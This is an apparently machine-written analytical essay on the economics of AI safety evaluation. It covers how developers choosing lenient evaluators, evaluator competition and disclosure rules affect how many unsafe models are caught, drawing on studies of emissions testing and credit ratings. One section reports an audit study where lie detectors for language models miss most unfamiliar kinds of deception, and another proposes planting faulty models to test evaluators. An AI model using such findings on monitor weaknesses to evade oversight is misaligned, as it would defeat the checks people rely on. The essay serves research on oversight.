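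Accuracy scores didn't noticeably change how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. The table compares the partial-disclosure groups with the groups that saw only names. The entries in the middle columns follow from the experiment's design.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system with a high score is a lemon | Chance that a system with a high score answers correctly | Extra right answers per ten decisions |
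|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 33% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 75% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

A lemon has a one in three chance of a high accuracy score in all three rows, but the score becomes much less useful as lemons become more common. With nine lemons, people would have done better to ignore the AI systems, since earlier studies suggest they could get 50% to 60% of the answers right themselves. Many kept using the systems anyway. An evaluator's certificate has the same weakness. If only developers with poor models apply to the evaluator, even a fairly low false-pass rate leaves many unsafe models among those that pass.

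Participants overestimated the number of lemons when it was low, underestimated it when it was high, and didn't improve much over 30 rounds. A simple label at the moment of choice helped them much more than experience did. AI buyers may also struggle to learn from experience which evaluators are lenient, because they get slower and less reliable feedback than these participants did.

Full disclosure raised earnings by the equivalent of about three right answers per ten decisions compared with seeing only names. Yet people handed only 58% of their decisions to AI, even though they could pick a system that was right 90% of the time. They lost the equivalent of about five right answers over the whole experiment. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and distrust of AI as possible reasons.

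The experiment tested how well people use labels on AI systems, and participants did not have to compare evaluators. The labels were honest, and participants could know how often a lemon got a high score, which no buyer knows about any AI evaluator. The sellers were also fixed, so they could not look for an easier test once buyers began to rely on the scores. These conditions made the task easier than the one buyers face when developers choose their own evaluators.

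The study by Erlei and colleagues can show even less about catastrophic risks, because its measure of quality did not include safety and the person who chose a bad system bore the whole cost. Suppose instead that a company would save $100,000 by using a model that has passed the lenient evaluator, and so has a 13.3% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe model would cost the company $50,000 and other people $5 million. The company understands the certificate perfectly, but it uses the model because its own expected loss is only about $7,000, while the expected cost to others is about $660,000. For harms like these, better labels would do little unless the company were liable for the damage or the people at risk had some say in the decision.

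### What a reader would need to see

Readers can't judge a pass from the result alone. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany each evaluation or form part of an existing report. It would describe who the auditors were, how they were chosen and paid, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed the work. The auditors would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

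The risk that remains after a pass can depend on who chose the evaluator, so readers need to know who chose in order to judge that risk. In the 100-developer example, when developers choose and half of buyers reject passes from lenient evaluators, every model with a lenient pass is unsafe. When a regulator assigns evaluators at random, a model with a lenient pass has only a 13.3% chance of being unsafe.

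Access and scope matter just as much, so readers should know how many working days the evaluator had, which version of the model it tested, whether it could switch off the safeguards, whether it spoke to staff, and which risks it did not examine.

Staufer and colleagues checked 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and February 2025. Only seven described the access or resources available to evaluators, and only three covered matters such as how evaluators were selected, conflicts of interest or contracts. Those three mostly described people hired to provide human scores for comparison, not the auditors.

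Many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, which might not seem to need a section on how the auditor was selected. But the seven from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes did no better on this point. None of the seven got any credit for reporting on the integrity of the process, and only three got credit for describing access. Staufer and colleagues scored what the reports disclosed, not how well anyone did the work, so a low score means only that readers couldn't rule out a lenient evaluation. The reports are also old by the standards of the field, and evaluators may have become more open since.

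Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only eight called for reporting on the integrity of the evaluation process, and only two called for reporting on access and resources.

The six main features of an audit card omit an important item, a list of earlier or abandoned evaluations. In the earlier example of developers that go from one evaluator to the next until one passes their model, a model that passes at the first attempt has a 5% chance of being unsafe, compared with 31% for one that passes after one failure and 78% after two, provided the developer changed nothing in between. The last evaluator may not know about the earlier failures, so it may fill in its card honestly and still badly mislead readers. The developer would have to supply the list, and someone would have to check it against the evaluators' own records.

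Even with that addition, few people may read the cards. Staufer and colleagues interviewed experts who said that policymakers have little time and tend to read evaluation reports for the main points, and that other evaluators currently use the reports more. The experts also described people judging evaluators informally, by reputation and by impressions of their work. A long card could help specialists without making ordinary buyers more attentive. If the specialists advised large customers, insurers or cloud platforms, that might be enough to pass the 8% threshold, but probably not the 83% one.

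An audit card describes how an evaluator worked, and a good reader can use it to guess how likely the evaluator was to miss something. Specialists would still lack the most important number, the evaluator's false-pass rate. To measure that rate, someone would have to give several evaluators the same models, with faults known to the tester but hidden from the evaluators, and publish how many each evaluator found.

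## When more evaluators lead to less screening

When developers can choose their auditors, doubling the number of audits can reduce the number of unsafe AI models that evaluators catch. Training more evaluators may therefore not remedy a shortage of them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an economic model of AI companies and the businesses that buy from them, does not include this effect because nobody in it chooses an auditor. It treats independent audit capacity as a fixed amount that raises the chance of finding usable evidence of harm.

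### Fifty more audits

Suppose the strict evaluator from the 100-developer example is the only evaluator, and it can examine 50 models. A regulator picks the 50 at random, and the other developers release theirs without an audit. About 10 of the 20 unsafe models go to the evaluator, which catches 9.

The lenient evaluator then opens and can audit 50 models. There is now enough capacity to audit every model, and the regulator requires it. If the regulator still assigns models at random, the strict evaluator catches 9 unsafe models as before, and the lenient evaluator catches 4 of the 10 that previously went unexamined, for a total of 13.

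Suppose developers can bid for the lenient places. If a release is worth P, the developer of an unsafe model would pay up to 0.5P to move from the strict evaluator to the lenient one, because its chance of passing would rise from 10% to 60%. The developer of a safe model would pay at most 0.08P. All 20 developers with unsafe models therefore get lenient places, and safe models fill the other 30. The lenient evaluator catches 8 of the unsafe models. The strict evaluator has no unsafe models to catch, and it wrongly blocks 5 of the 50 safe models it examines.

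| | Audits | Unsafe models caught, of 20 | Safe models blocked, of 80 | Unsafe share of released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strict audits, assigned at random | 50 | 9 | 4 | 12.6% |
| 50 strict and 50 lenient, assigned at random | 100 | 13 | 4.8 | 8.5% |
| 50 strict and 50 lenient, developers bid | 100 | 8 | 5.6 | 13.9% |
| 100 strict audits | 100 | 18 | 8 | 2.7% |

The number of audits doubles between the first row and the third, but evaluators catch one fewer unsafe model and block more safe ones. The audit count is therefore a poor measure of oversight here. The same thing could happen without a literal auction. Developers could pay higher fees, book earlier or accept a longer wait, and those with unsafe models would do more of each.

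The fall from 9 to 8 depends on the random baseline. If developers had originally been free to skip the audit and sell their models for the same price, those with unsafe models would have skipped it, and the strict evaluator would have caught none. Compulsory audits with a choice of evaluator would then raise the number caught from 0 to 8. AI evaluation is mostly voluntary, so voluntary auditing may be the more realistic baseline.

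The fall also depends on buyers and the regulator accepting a lenient pass. If they rejected lenient passes, developers would compete for the 50 strict places. A strict place is worth 0.9P to the developer of a safe model and 0.1P to the developer of an unsafe one, so safe models would take all 50. No unsafe model would reach the market, even though the strict evaluator would have examined none of them. But 30 safe models would also stay off the market because no places were left, and 5 more would fail the strict evaluation.

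### How much diversion it takes

The damage comes from diversion, the movement of unsafe models from a stricter examination to a weaker one. If x of the 20 unsafe models go to the lenient evaluator and the rest go to the strict one, the two evaluators catch 18 − x/2 of them. Random assignment makes x equal to 10, so they catch 13. The total falls below the original 9 only if x is greater than 18, so with these error rates the expansion does net harm only if nearly every unsafe model goes to the lenient evaluator.

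Real developers may not know enough about their models to sort themselves this completely. Suppose that only half of the developers with unsafe models know their models are unsafe and get places with the lenient evaluator, and that the remaining places are assigned at random. About 14 unsafe models then go to the lenient evaluator, and the two evaluators together catch about 11. That is worse than random assignment but better than having only the 50 strict audits.

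If the lenient evaluator were worse, much less diversion would be enough to do harm. If it caught only 10% of unsafe models, screening would be worse than before the expansion once 12 of the 20 went to it, 2 more than would go there by chance. If it caught none, any diversion would make screening worse.

The effect also depends on how many models already get a strict examination. The next table keeps the original error rates and adds enough lenient places for every model to be audited.

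| Strict audits before the expansion | Unsafe models caught before | Caught after, assigned at random | Caught after, if every unsafe model goes to the lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| 80 | 14.4 | 16 | 8 |

With 20 strict audits, even complete diversion more than doubles the number caught, because most unsafe models would otherwise have gone unexamined. With 80, random assignment raises the number caught by less than 2, while complete diversion lowers it by more than 6. Complete diversion breaks even at about 44 strict audits.

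New capacity therefore helps when it reaches models that nobody would have examined, when it is as strict as existing capacity, or when someone other than the developer assigns it. It does harm when it lets developers of unsafe models avoid a stricter examination. A regulator that can add only weak evaluators could still use them safely by first drawing the 50 models for the strict evaluator, then sending the rest to the lenient one. This gives the 13 in the second row of the first table and leaves developers with nothing to bid for.

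### What happened when testers gained rivals

The example holds each evaluator's standards fixed. In practice, an evaluator that fears losing clients may relax its standards when a rival opens, which would weaken screening even if no developer switched evaluators.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), which looks at garages that test car emissions in New York State. The state licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the fee, so they can't compete on price. They earn much more from repairs and servicing than from testing, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the following year. A garage therefore has a reason to pass a car that should fail.

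The researchers had records of 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and fleet depots from 2007 to 2010. They counted how many others were within 0.2 miles of each site and compared pass rates, adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the area. Each additional neighbour was associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first neighbour seems to have had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were five or six.

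Busy districts differ from quiet ones in many ways, so something other than competition could explain the correlation. The best evidence that competition is the cause is that the effect appeared only where garages could gain from leniency and had a way to provide it. Depots that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not pass more cars when there were more garages nearby. Garages with more competitors nearby also did not pass more luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around.

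The strongest check used a change in the test itself. Mechanics can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made faults in the newer cars harder to hide. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had practically no effect on that of the newer ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants several competing evaluators, because leaving less room for manipulation removed most of the harm from competition. However, AI evaluations currently leave far more to the evaluator's discretion than these computer-based car tests do.

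New garages responded most to competition. With no rivals nearby, their pass rate was about 1 percentage point lower than that of established garages, but each rival raised it by about 0.3 points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. On those figures, new garages with five or more rivals were more lenient than established ones facing the same competition. Most new garages closed within two years, so they had little reputation to protect and badly needed customers. An AI evaluation start-up could easily be in the same position.

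Licensing did not prevent any of this. In 2010, state inspectors audited every station at least once, sometimes undercover, and made nearly 7,000 visits in all. The state revoked 66 licences that year and suspended 109.

Credit ratings are a second case. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American corporate bonds until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to see how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006.

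Their ratings rose as Fitch's share grew. An increase of 14 percentage points in that share (one standard deviation) went with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the figure was about one in nine. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which gain more from a good rating.

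The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Ratings also explained less of the variation in bond yields, so the agencies had not simply moved every company up the scale by the same amount.

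Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all of these bonds whether or not the issuer paid. A company could add a Fitch rating but could not drop the other two. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, giving it less reason to do costly, careful work. If they are right, an AI developer that never changed evaluators would still get a less careful examination when new evaluators appeared.

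Other economists dispute the finding. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share alone. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) used the same measure of competition and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence from car testing is stronger, because it has a natural comparison group and a change in the rules.

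The entry of a new evaluator has also led to more screening. A.M. Best was for decades the only important agency that rated the financial strength of American insurers. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s, and its full ratings of property and liability insurers rose from 25 in 1992 to more than 250 by the end of the decade. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market*, estimated each insurer's risk of insolvency from public data and found that S&P set a higher standard than A.M. Best for a similar grade. Insurers that sought a second rating from S&P tended to be better than average for their A.M. Best grade.

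S&P could enter with a stricter standard because A.M. Best's grades were broad and the best insurers in each grade wanted to stand out. Ratings also mattered to customers, since brokers who sell insurance to companies often won't recommend an insurer that A.M. Best grades below A−. Insurers got an S&P rating on top of their A.M. Best rating, so they couldn't use S&P to avoid A.M. Best. Similarly, an AI evaluator that offered a harder test to developers who had already passed the usual one would give developers little chance to avoid the usual one.

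Results for government debt are mixed even within one study. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. It also found that stricter regulation of the agencies weakened their tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

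*Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (Hancart, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for standards to fall. In the model, two organisations, such as employers or universities, each announce a test, and candidates who know their own ability apply to one of them. When both organisations have room for everyone, they end up choosing the easiest tests that are still useful. Such a test reliably identifies the weakest candidates, but passing it is only weak evidence of ability. When places are scarce, an organisation that is already full gains nothing by attracting more applicants, so both choose the hardest test available. One may specialise in strong candidates while the other takes the rest.

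Hancart notes that the organisations could also be competing certifiers. If so, a shortage of evaluators helps keep standards up, and adding more removes that protection. The comparison is loose because Hancart's organisations want good candidates for their own sake, while an evaluator that depends on fees may be willing to examine anyone.

Every car in New York already needed a test, and the two older agencies already rated nearly every corporate bond. New testers and rating agencies could therefore only compete for existing clients. Both cases match the bottom row of the table on strict audits, where extra capacity brings the least benefit and the greatest risk of harm.

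### Scarce experts and crowded evaluators

New evaluation organisations may hire from existing ones, so more organisations do not necessarily mean more skilled evaluators. Brundage and colleagues put the specialised workforce at a few hundred people.

Suppose the strict evaluator's staff spend 20 working days on each of 50 models. Some of them then leave to start new firms, and between them the same people examine all 100 models for 10 days each. They catch more unsafe models only if a 10-day audit catches more than 45% of the unsafe models it examines. If each day of testing had the same chance of finding a fault that earlier days had missed, a test that caught 90% in 20 days would catch 68% in 10. The number caught would rise from 9 to almost 14, so spreading the experts more thinly would be a good idea.

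But evaluators can't start testing on the first day. If they need 8 days to get access and learn how the system works, a 20-day audit leaves 12 days for testing and a 10-day audit leaves only 2. The shorter audit would then catch 32% of unsafe models, and the total would fall from 9 to about 6. The break-even set-up time is between six and seven days. Each new organisation also has to set up its own security, contracts and testing software. Shared tools and standard terms of access would reduce this work.

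An evaluator may have more applicants than it can handle. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, analyses this problem for scientific journals whose reviewers can read only some of the papers they receive. A journal can reject the unread papers or check them with a faster, less accurate tool. Rejecting them makes the journal's approval worth less, even though it seems the better way to protect the journal's reputation. Some of the rejected papers are good, so readers have less reason to think badly of papers without the journal's approval.

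The same thing can happen in the 100-developer example. Suppose all the developers apply to the strict evaluator, which can examine 50 models, and buyers see only whether a model has a certificate. Developers can still sell models without one, but at a lower price.

| What happens to the other 50 models | Risk that a certified model is unsafe | Risk that an uncertified model is unsafe | Difference, in percentage points |
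|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator refuses them unread | 2.7% | 30% | 27 |
| They take the lenient test for the same certificate | 8.5% | 73% | 65 |
| They take the strict test | 2.7% | 69% | 67 |

Refusing the extra applicants keeps the certificate reliable, but 40 of the 50 models turned away are safe. Buyers learn little from a missing certificate, so developers have less reason to want a certificate. The lenient test makes the certificate less reliable but more valuable to its holders. In Fourie's example, where reviewers read one paper in four without error, refusal makes approval more valuable only if fewer than 41% of papers are good.

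This argument for using extra evaluators, even weak ones, has two limits. Buyers who accept at most a 5% risk would reject the less reliable certificate, even if it is better than no certificate. The effect also disappears if the certificate shows which test the model took, so a short-staffed AI evaluator would do better to label its quick checks as such.

Fourie also considers what happens when authors can use the journal's screening tool themselves. They can then fix whatever the tool would flag without improving the paper. If this is easy enough, every paper the tool screens passes. Developers could do the same with a public test by training a model to pass it. Fifty extra audits based on such a test would leave the total caught at 9, even though every model would have been audited.

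### Monitoring that creates work without reducing harm

Even a regulator that does its own monitoring can do more of it and gain nothing. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a regulator that invests in detection and a company that can respond by changing its behaviour just enough to avoid being recognised. The regulator then has to detect the changed behaviour as well.

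A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this works. A company earns $1 million a month from a harmful practice. Each time the regulator detects it, the company pays a $3 million fine, and it can spend another $1 million to disguise the practice and carry on. The best response depends on the monthly chance of detection:

| Monthly chance of detection | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Disguises the practice after every detection and continues |
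| 25% to 33% | Continues until the first detection, then stops |
| Above 33% | Never starts |

Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20% doubles the regulator's caseload, from 1.2 to 2.4 a year, but never stops the harm. Raising it to 30% ends the practice at the first detection. Jin and colleagues find similar thresholds in their full model and conclude that partial investment in monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. They also find that the threshold rises if the company can use AI to make disguises cheaper. In the simplified case, cutting the cost of a disguise from $1 million to $200,000 raises the first threshold from 25% to 31%.

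Congestion becomes more serious when people must check what an automated monitor flags. If they have time to review only some of the flags, reducing false alarms can help more than improving detection. Suppose an automated test flags 18 of the 20 unsafe models and 8 of the 80 safe ones, and experts have time to review half of these 26 flags. If they choose at random and developers release everything else, they catch 9 unsafe models on average. A more sensitive test flags all 20 unsafe models but also 24 safe ones. The experts can still review only 13, so they catch about 6. A test that flagged 18 unsafe models, as the first did, but only 2% of safe ones would let them catch about 12.

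In the model by Jin and colleagues, nobody chooses an evaluator, so it describes a separate problem from diversion, with a different remedy. Assigning evaluators at random would stop diversion, but it wouldn't prevent a developer from repeatedly patching an AI model to get past the same test. Larger penalties or a big enough increase in detection would prevent that.

### Whether AI needs more evaluation teams

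People who work on AI safety have argued about whether having more evaluation teams would be good. Those who worry about it share Scholl's fear that developers would favour lenient teams, but a weak team can also do damage when the developer didn't choose it for its leniency. If a well-known consultancy persuades a developer to adopt a modest set of tests, the developer may feel that it has dealt with evaluation and decline a more demanding proposal aimed at catastrophic risks. Rival teams may also keep their best methods to themselves, which would leave each of them weaker than a single team that knew all of those methods.

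Others reply that nobody could restrict evaluation to one team, and that several teams are more likely to invent better methods. They would rather change what the teams compete for. If developers fear that a faulty release will hurt their share price, they may choose whichever team finds the most faults. This incentive would work better for faults that customers notice quickly than for rare and catastrophic ones.

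One suggestion is to hide models with planted faults among the real ones each team examines, which would also show how often each team passes a faulty model. But someone would have to build convincing dangerous models and keep them secure. A team might also guess which model was real if it knew a developer had just finished training one. Adding faults to copies of an existing model would be cheaper than training faulty ones from scratch.

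Another suggestion is to make the evaluator pay the developer a penalty when it misses something. The penalty would have to be well below the developer's own loss, or the developer might profit from a failure. Like liability insurance, such a penalty would do little about the largest catastrophes.

Brundage and colleagues give a commercial reason to expand auditing. Without credible audits, every company or government agency that wants to use an advanced model has to evaluate it for itself. A shared assessment would save that work, and audit credentials could help a developer win contracts, particularly from governments and regulated industries. This argument depends on buyers looking closely at those credentials, which procurement departments might do because they already check suppliers' credentials.

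The strongest reason to add evaluators is that the existing ones were overstretched in 2026. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Several teams often had to share one connection to the model, and they reached its usage cap before they could run large tests. The tests were also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a harder test of hacking ability would require him to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

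But these are shortages of time, access and money, and adding organisations would not necessarily relieve them. If a developer allows testers a million queries before release and a thorough examination needs 250,000, four teams can each do one. Eight teams would get 125,000 each, and none could finish without dividing the work. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testing periods were short and connections limited because developers provide access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A new team would depend equally on that goodwill, and it would give developers another alternative to a team that asked for too much.

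For this reason, rules that guarantee evaluators more days and more queries would probably improve screening more than an equal effort to found new organisations. They would make existing evaluators stricter without giving developers a way to avoid any of them.

New evaluators would be most useful for developers that nobody examines now, and for the frequent updates that developers release without a fresh assessment. In those cases, the alternative to a mediocre evaluation is no evaluation, as in the top row of the table on strict audits. The danger is greater at the few leading developers that already work with demanding evaluators, because a more accommodating one could replace them. Developers that hire a new evaluator could reasonably be required to keep their existing one for a time, as insurers kept their A.M. Best ratings when they sought ratings from S&P.

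## When a better-informed evaluator improves or worsens outcomes

More time, more queries and deeper access make an evaluator's findings more accurate. They can also change which models are evaluated, because a developer that expects a better evaluator to find a fault may not hire one. Whether screening improves depends on which effect is larger, and that depends mostly on whether the developer can release its model without an evaluation.

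### What access, data and computing power add

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the first effect on three audit tasks. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

In the first task, the auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The model's outputs already contain the answer, so seeing inside the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's network was fairly large.

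In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors by how often they ranked a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the model's inner workings raised the average score to about 0.69, which is still far from reliable.

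The third task was to detect lies by four language models, each with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The last column of this table is only an illustration. It assumes that the auditor's suspicion scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and that the auditor accepts false alarms on 10% of honest replies.

| What the auditor has | Kind of lie | Detection score | Lies missed |
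|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no inner layers | Familiar | 0.90 | 30% |
| 100 transcripts, one inner layer | Familiar | 0.92 | 24% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one inner layer | Familiar | 0.98 | 5% |
| 3,000 transcripts, every layer studied | Familiar | 0.99 | 2% |
| 3,000 transcripts, every layer studied | New | 0.67 | 75% |

Access to one inner layer gave the auditor nearly all the benefit of seeing inside the model. A developer worried about its trade secrets could therefore offer limited access without weakening the audit much, at least for this task.

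The last row is more troubling because an auditor trained on one kind of lie was poor at detecting others, and beyond about 560 transcripts, extra data tended to make it worse at them. Goyal and colleagues think it may have learned details specific to the lies in its training data. Most of those details would be useless against a model that deceived people in a way the evaluator had never seen. The developer might have seen that kind of deception while training the model, and would then know that passing the evaluation meant little.

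The lies in this study came from a benchmark, and the researchers had instructed the models to tell many of them. Better auditing methods might also get more from the same information. But the study shows that access, data and computing power can turn a mediocre test into a good one, and that the right mixture depends on the question.

### Whether unsafe models still arrive

Suppose evaluation is voluntary for the 100 developers, 20 of whom have unsafe models and know it. Compared with releasing a model unaudited, a pass leaves the developer 10 units better off, and a fail leaves it 2 units worse off because it has to repair the model and release it late. If the evaluator passes a share b of unsafe models, the developer of an unsafe model gains 10b − 2(1 − b) on average by applying. Applying therefore benefits that developer only if b is above 1/6, or about 17%.

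In the next table, the evaluator also fails 10% of safe models. All 80 developers with safe models apply in every row because each expects to gain 8.8.

| False-pass rate | Unsafe models submitted | Unsafe models caught | Unsafe models released | Unsafe share of certified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 14.3% |
| 30% | 20 | 14 | 6 | 7.7% |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 4 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

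Better information improves screening until the false-pass rate falls to 1/6. Just above that rate, the evaluator catches almost 17 unsafe models. Just below it, developers submit only safe models, so the evaluator catches no unsafe ones and its certificate is perfectly reliable. This change benefits people who buy only certified models, but leaves people whom an uncertified model could harm much worse off.

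Publishing failures, as suggested earlier, relies on the same deterrent. It helps buyers who read certificates, but it improves safety only if those buyers also refuse anything without a certificate.

The result is weaker when some developers don't know that their models are unsafe, because they apply to the better evaluator, which catches 90% of their models. Even so, lowering the false-pass rate from 30% to 10% increases the total caught only if more than 78% of the developers with unsafe models are unaware of the problem. A developer may know about one fault but not another, so it would be a mistake to assume that developers are either fully aware or completely unaware.

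An evaluator could also keep developers of unsafe models applying by reducing their loss from failing. If its knowledge of the model helped developers repair faults quickly, and that loss fell from 2 to below 1.1, all 20 developers would apply even with a 10% false-pass rate, and the evaluator would catch 18 of them.

The original result reverses if developers can't release models without an audit. Every model then has to go to the evaluator, so cutting its false-pass rate from 30% to 10% raises the number of models it correctly fails from 14 to 18. This holds only if developers can't go to a weaker evaluator instead.

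A milder approach is to penalise developers that release models without an evaluation. Buyers could pay less for these models, or regulators could inspect them first. With a 10% false-pass rate, a penalty above 0.8 is enough to bring the unsafe models back to evaluation, provided outsiders can see that a model failed and the developer then repaired it. If the evaluator keeps failures secret, a repaired model looks the same as one that nobody examined and gets the same penalty. The penalty then has to exceed 8, nearly the whole value of a pass.

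Unravelling should create such a penalty without help from regulators, but the economist V. Joseph Hotz and a co-author found that companies may stay silent even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can force them into a price war.

### What developers choose not to find out

A developer may run fewer tests if it expects an evaluator with deep access to read the results. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found a similar paradox, in which a seller will test its product and disclose the result unless disclosure is compulsory.

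In a variant of the earlier example, a developer doesn't know which of the five failure rates from 1% to 5% its model has, and each is equally likely. Without a disclosure rule, sceptical buyers assume 5% if the developer stays silent, so it can only gain by testing and publishing. If it must publish any result it has, buyers know that a silent developer never tested, so they assume the average, 3%. A test would also show 3% on average, so the developer has no reason to pay for one.

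Requiring developers to say which tests they have run could discourage testing, because buyers would no longer suspect a developer that skipped a test of hiding a bad result. This drawback is smaller if buyers already do not treat silence as a bad sign, since developers then have little to gain from testing even without the law. Developers also test models to improve them, regardless of what becomes public. A law could avoid the problem by requiring particular tests as well as disclosure.

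Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a firm that decides how much to learn about its product and may face a fine for withholding what it finds. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages the firm from investigating. They conclude that the best policy may allow some selective reporting.

An evaluator that becomes better at discovering hidden results can stop developers from testing at all. In a hypothetical example, 100 developers each decide whether to run an accurate internal test that costs 1. Each expects a good result 80% of the time, which is worth 3. A bad result costs the developer 10 if the evaluator discovers it and nothing if it stays hidden. If the evaluator discovers 60% of hidden results, testing is worth 0.2 on average, so all the developers test and the evaluator discovers 12 of the 20 bad results.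 If it discovers 80%, testing loses each developer 0.2 on average, so none of them test and there are no bad results to discover. The developers also lose the chance to find faults and fix them quietly.

An evaluator that runs its own tests is less exposed to this problem than one that mainly reviews the developer's files. It could also count an untested danger as a finding against the developer, so that the developer is no longer better off skipping a test than getting a bad result.

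A better-informed evaluator may also reduce scrutiny from other companies. In *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, Plambeck and Taylor (2015) found that when a regulator tests products, competitors have less reason to test one another's, and companies may then make less effort to comply. They favour relying on competitors' tests in industries with a moderate number of companies that have strong brands and high quality. The leading AI developers have strong brands, but there may be too few of them, and a rival can't easily test a model before release.

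### Publishing less to examine more

An evaluator doesn't have to publish everything it learns. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, show that a certifier can inform the public better by publishing coarse grades instead of exact scores, because sellers of middling quality are then more willing to apply for certification.

In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, sellers know their own quality, and buyers value a product at its expected quality. Suppose applying costs a seller 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a seller of quality x nets x − 0.4 by applying. If everyone below x does not apply, a seller without a certificate receives that group's average quality, x/2. These amounts are equal when x is 0.8, so only the top fifth of sellers apply.

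If the certifier instead publishes only a pass, for quality above 0.5, products that pass are worth 0.75 on average and the rest 0.25. The difference of 0.5 covers the cost of applying, so the makers of all products in the upper half apply. Under a third scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honours grading, the certifier gives some products a plain pass and publishes exact scores for the best.

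| What the certifier publishes | Sellers who apply | Buyers' average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.083 |
| Exact scores | 20% | 0.043 |
| A pass above 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 |
| A pass above 0.4, exact scores above 0.8 | 60% | 0.011 |

Exact scores leave buyers with a larger error than a simple pass does only when applying costs more than about 0.31, which is high given that the best product is worth 1. If applying cost 0.1, buyers' error would be 0.0007 with exact scores and 0.021 with a simple pass. Honours grading produces a smaller error than either at both costs.

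The theory applies only to voluntary certification, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked whether real labels fit it. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in mostly rich countries, only 5 gave exact scores or more than a few grades, whereas all 5 compulsory labels did. But 5 compulsory labels is a small sample, and governments may have had other reasons for wanting detail.

For AI, this suggests giving evaluators full access while limiting what they publish about developers that pass. A developer whose model would pass narrowly might then agree to an examination it would otherwise refuse. Buyers would learn more, but the evaluator would not catch more unsafe models, because in the theoretical model sellers who would fail know it and never apply. Publishing only that a model passed also hides how narrowly it did so, which matters a great deal when the danger is a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

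Two related models lead to different conclusions about how much to trust coarse grades that serve the industry. In *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, by Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor, rating agencies use coarse grades to maximise their revenue, yet society may still be better off than with precise ones. By contrast, *Test Design* predicts that simple pass/fail tests will dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and finds that a higher standard would make the market more efficient. A government that accepts pass/fail certificates should therefore pay close attention to the standard the evaluator sets for passing.

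### Knowing where to look

When companies can't refuse an inspection, an inspector can use better information to choose which companies to visit. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters with an environmental regulator in India. Unlike the separate Gujarat trial of private auditors, this experiment used inspectors who worked for the regulator. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

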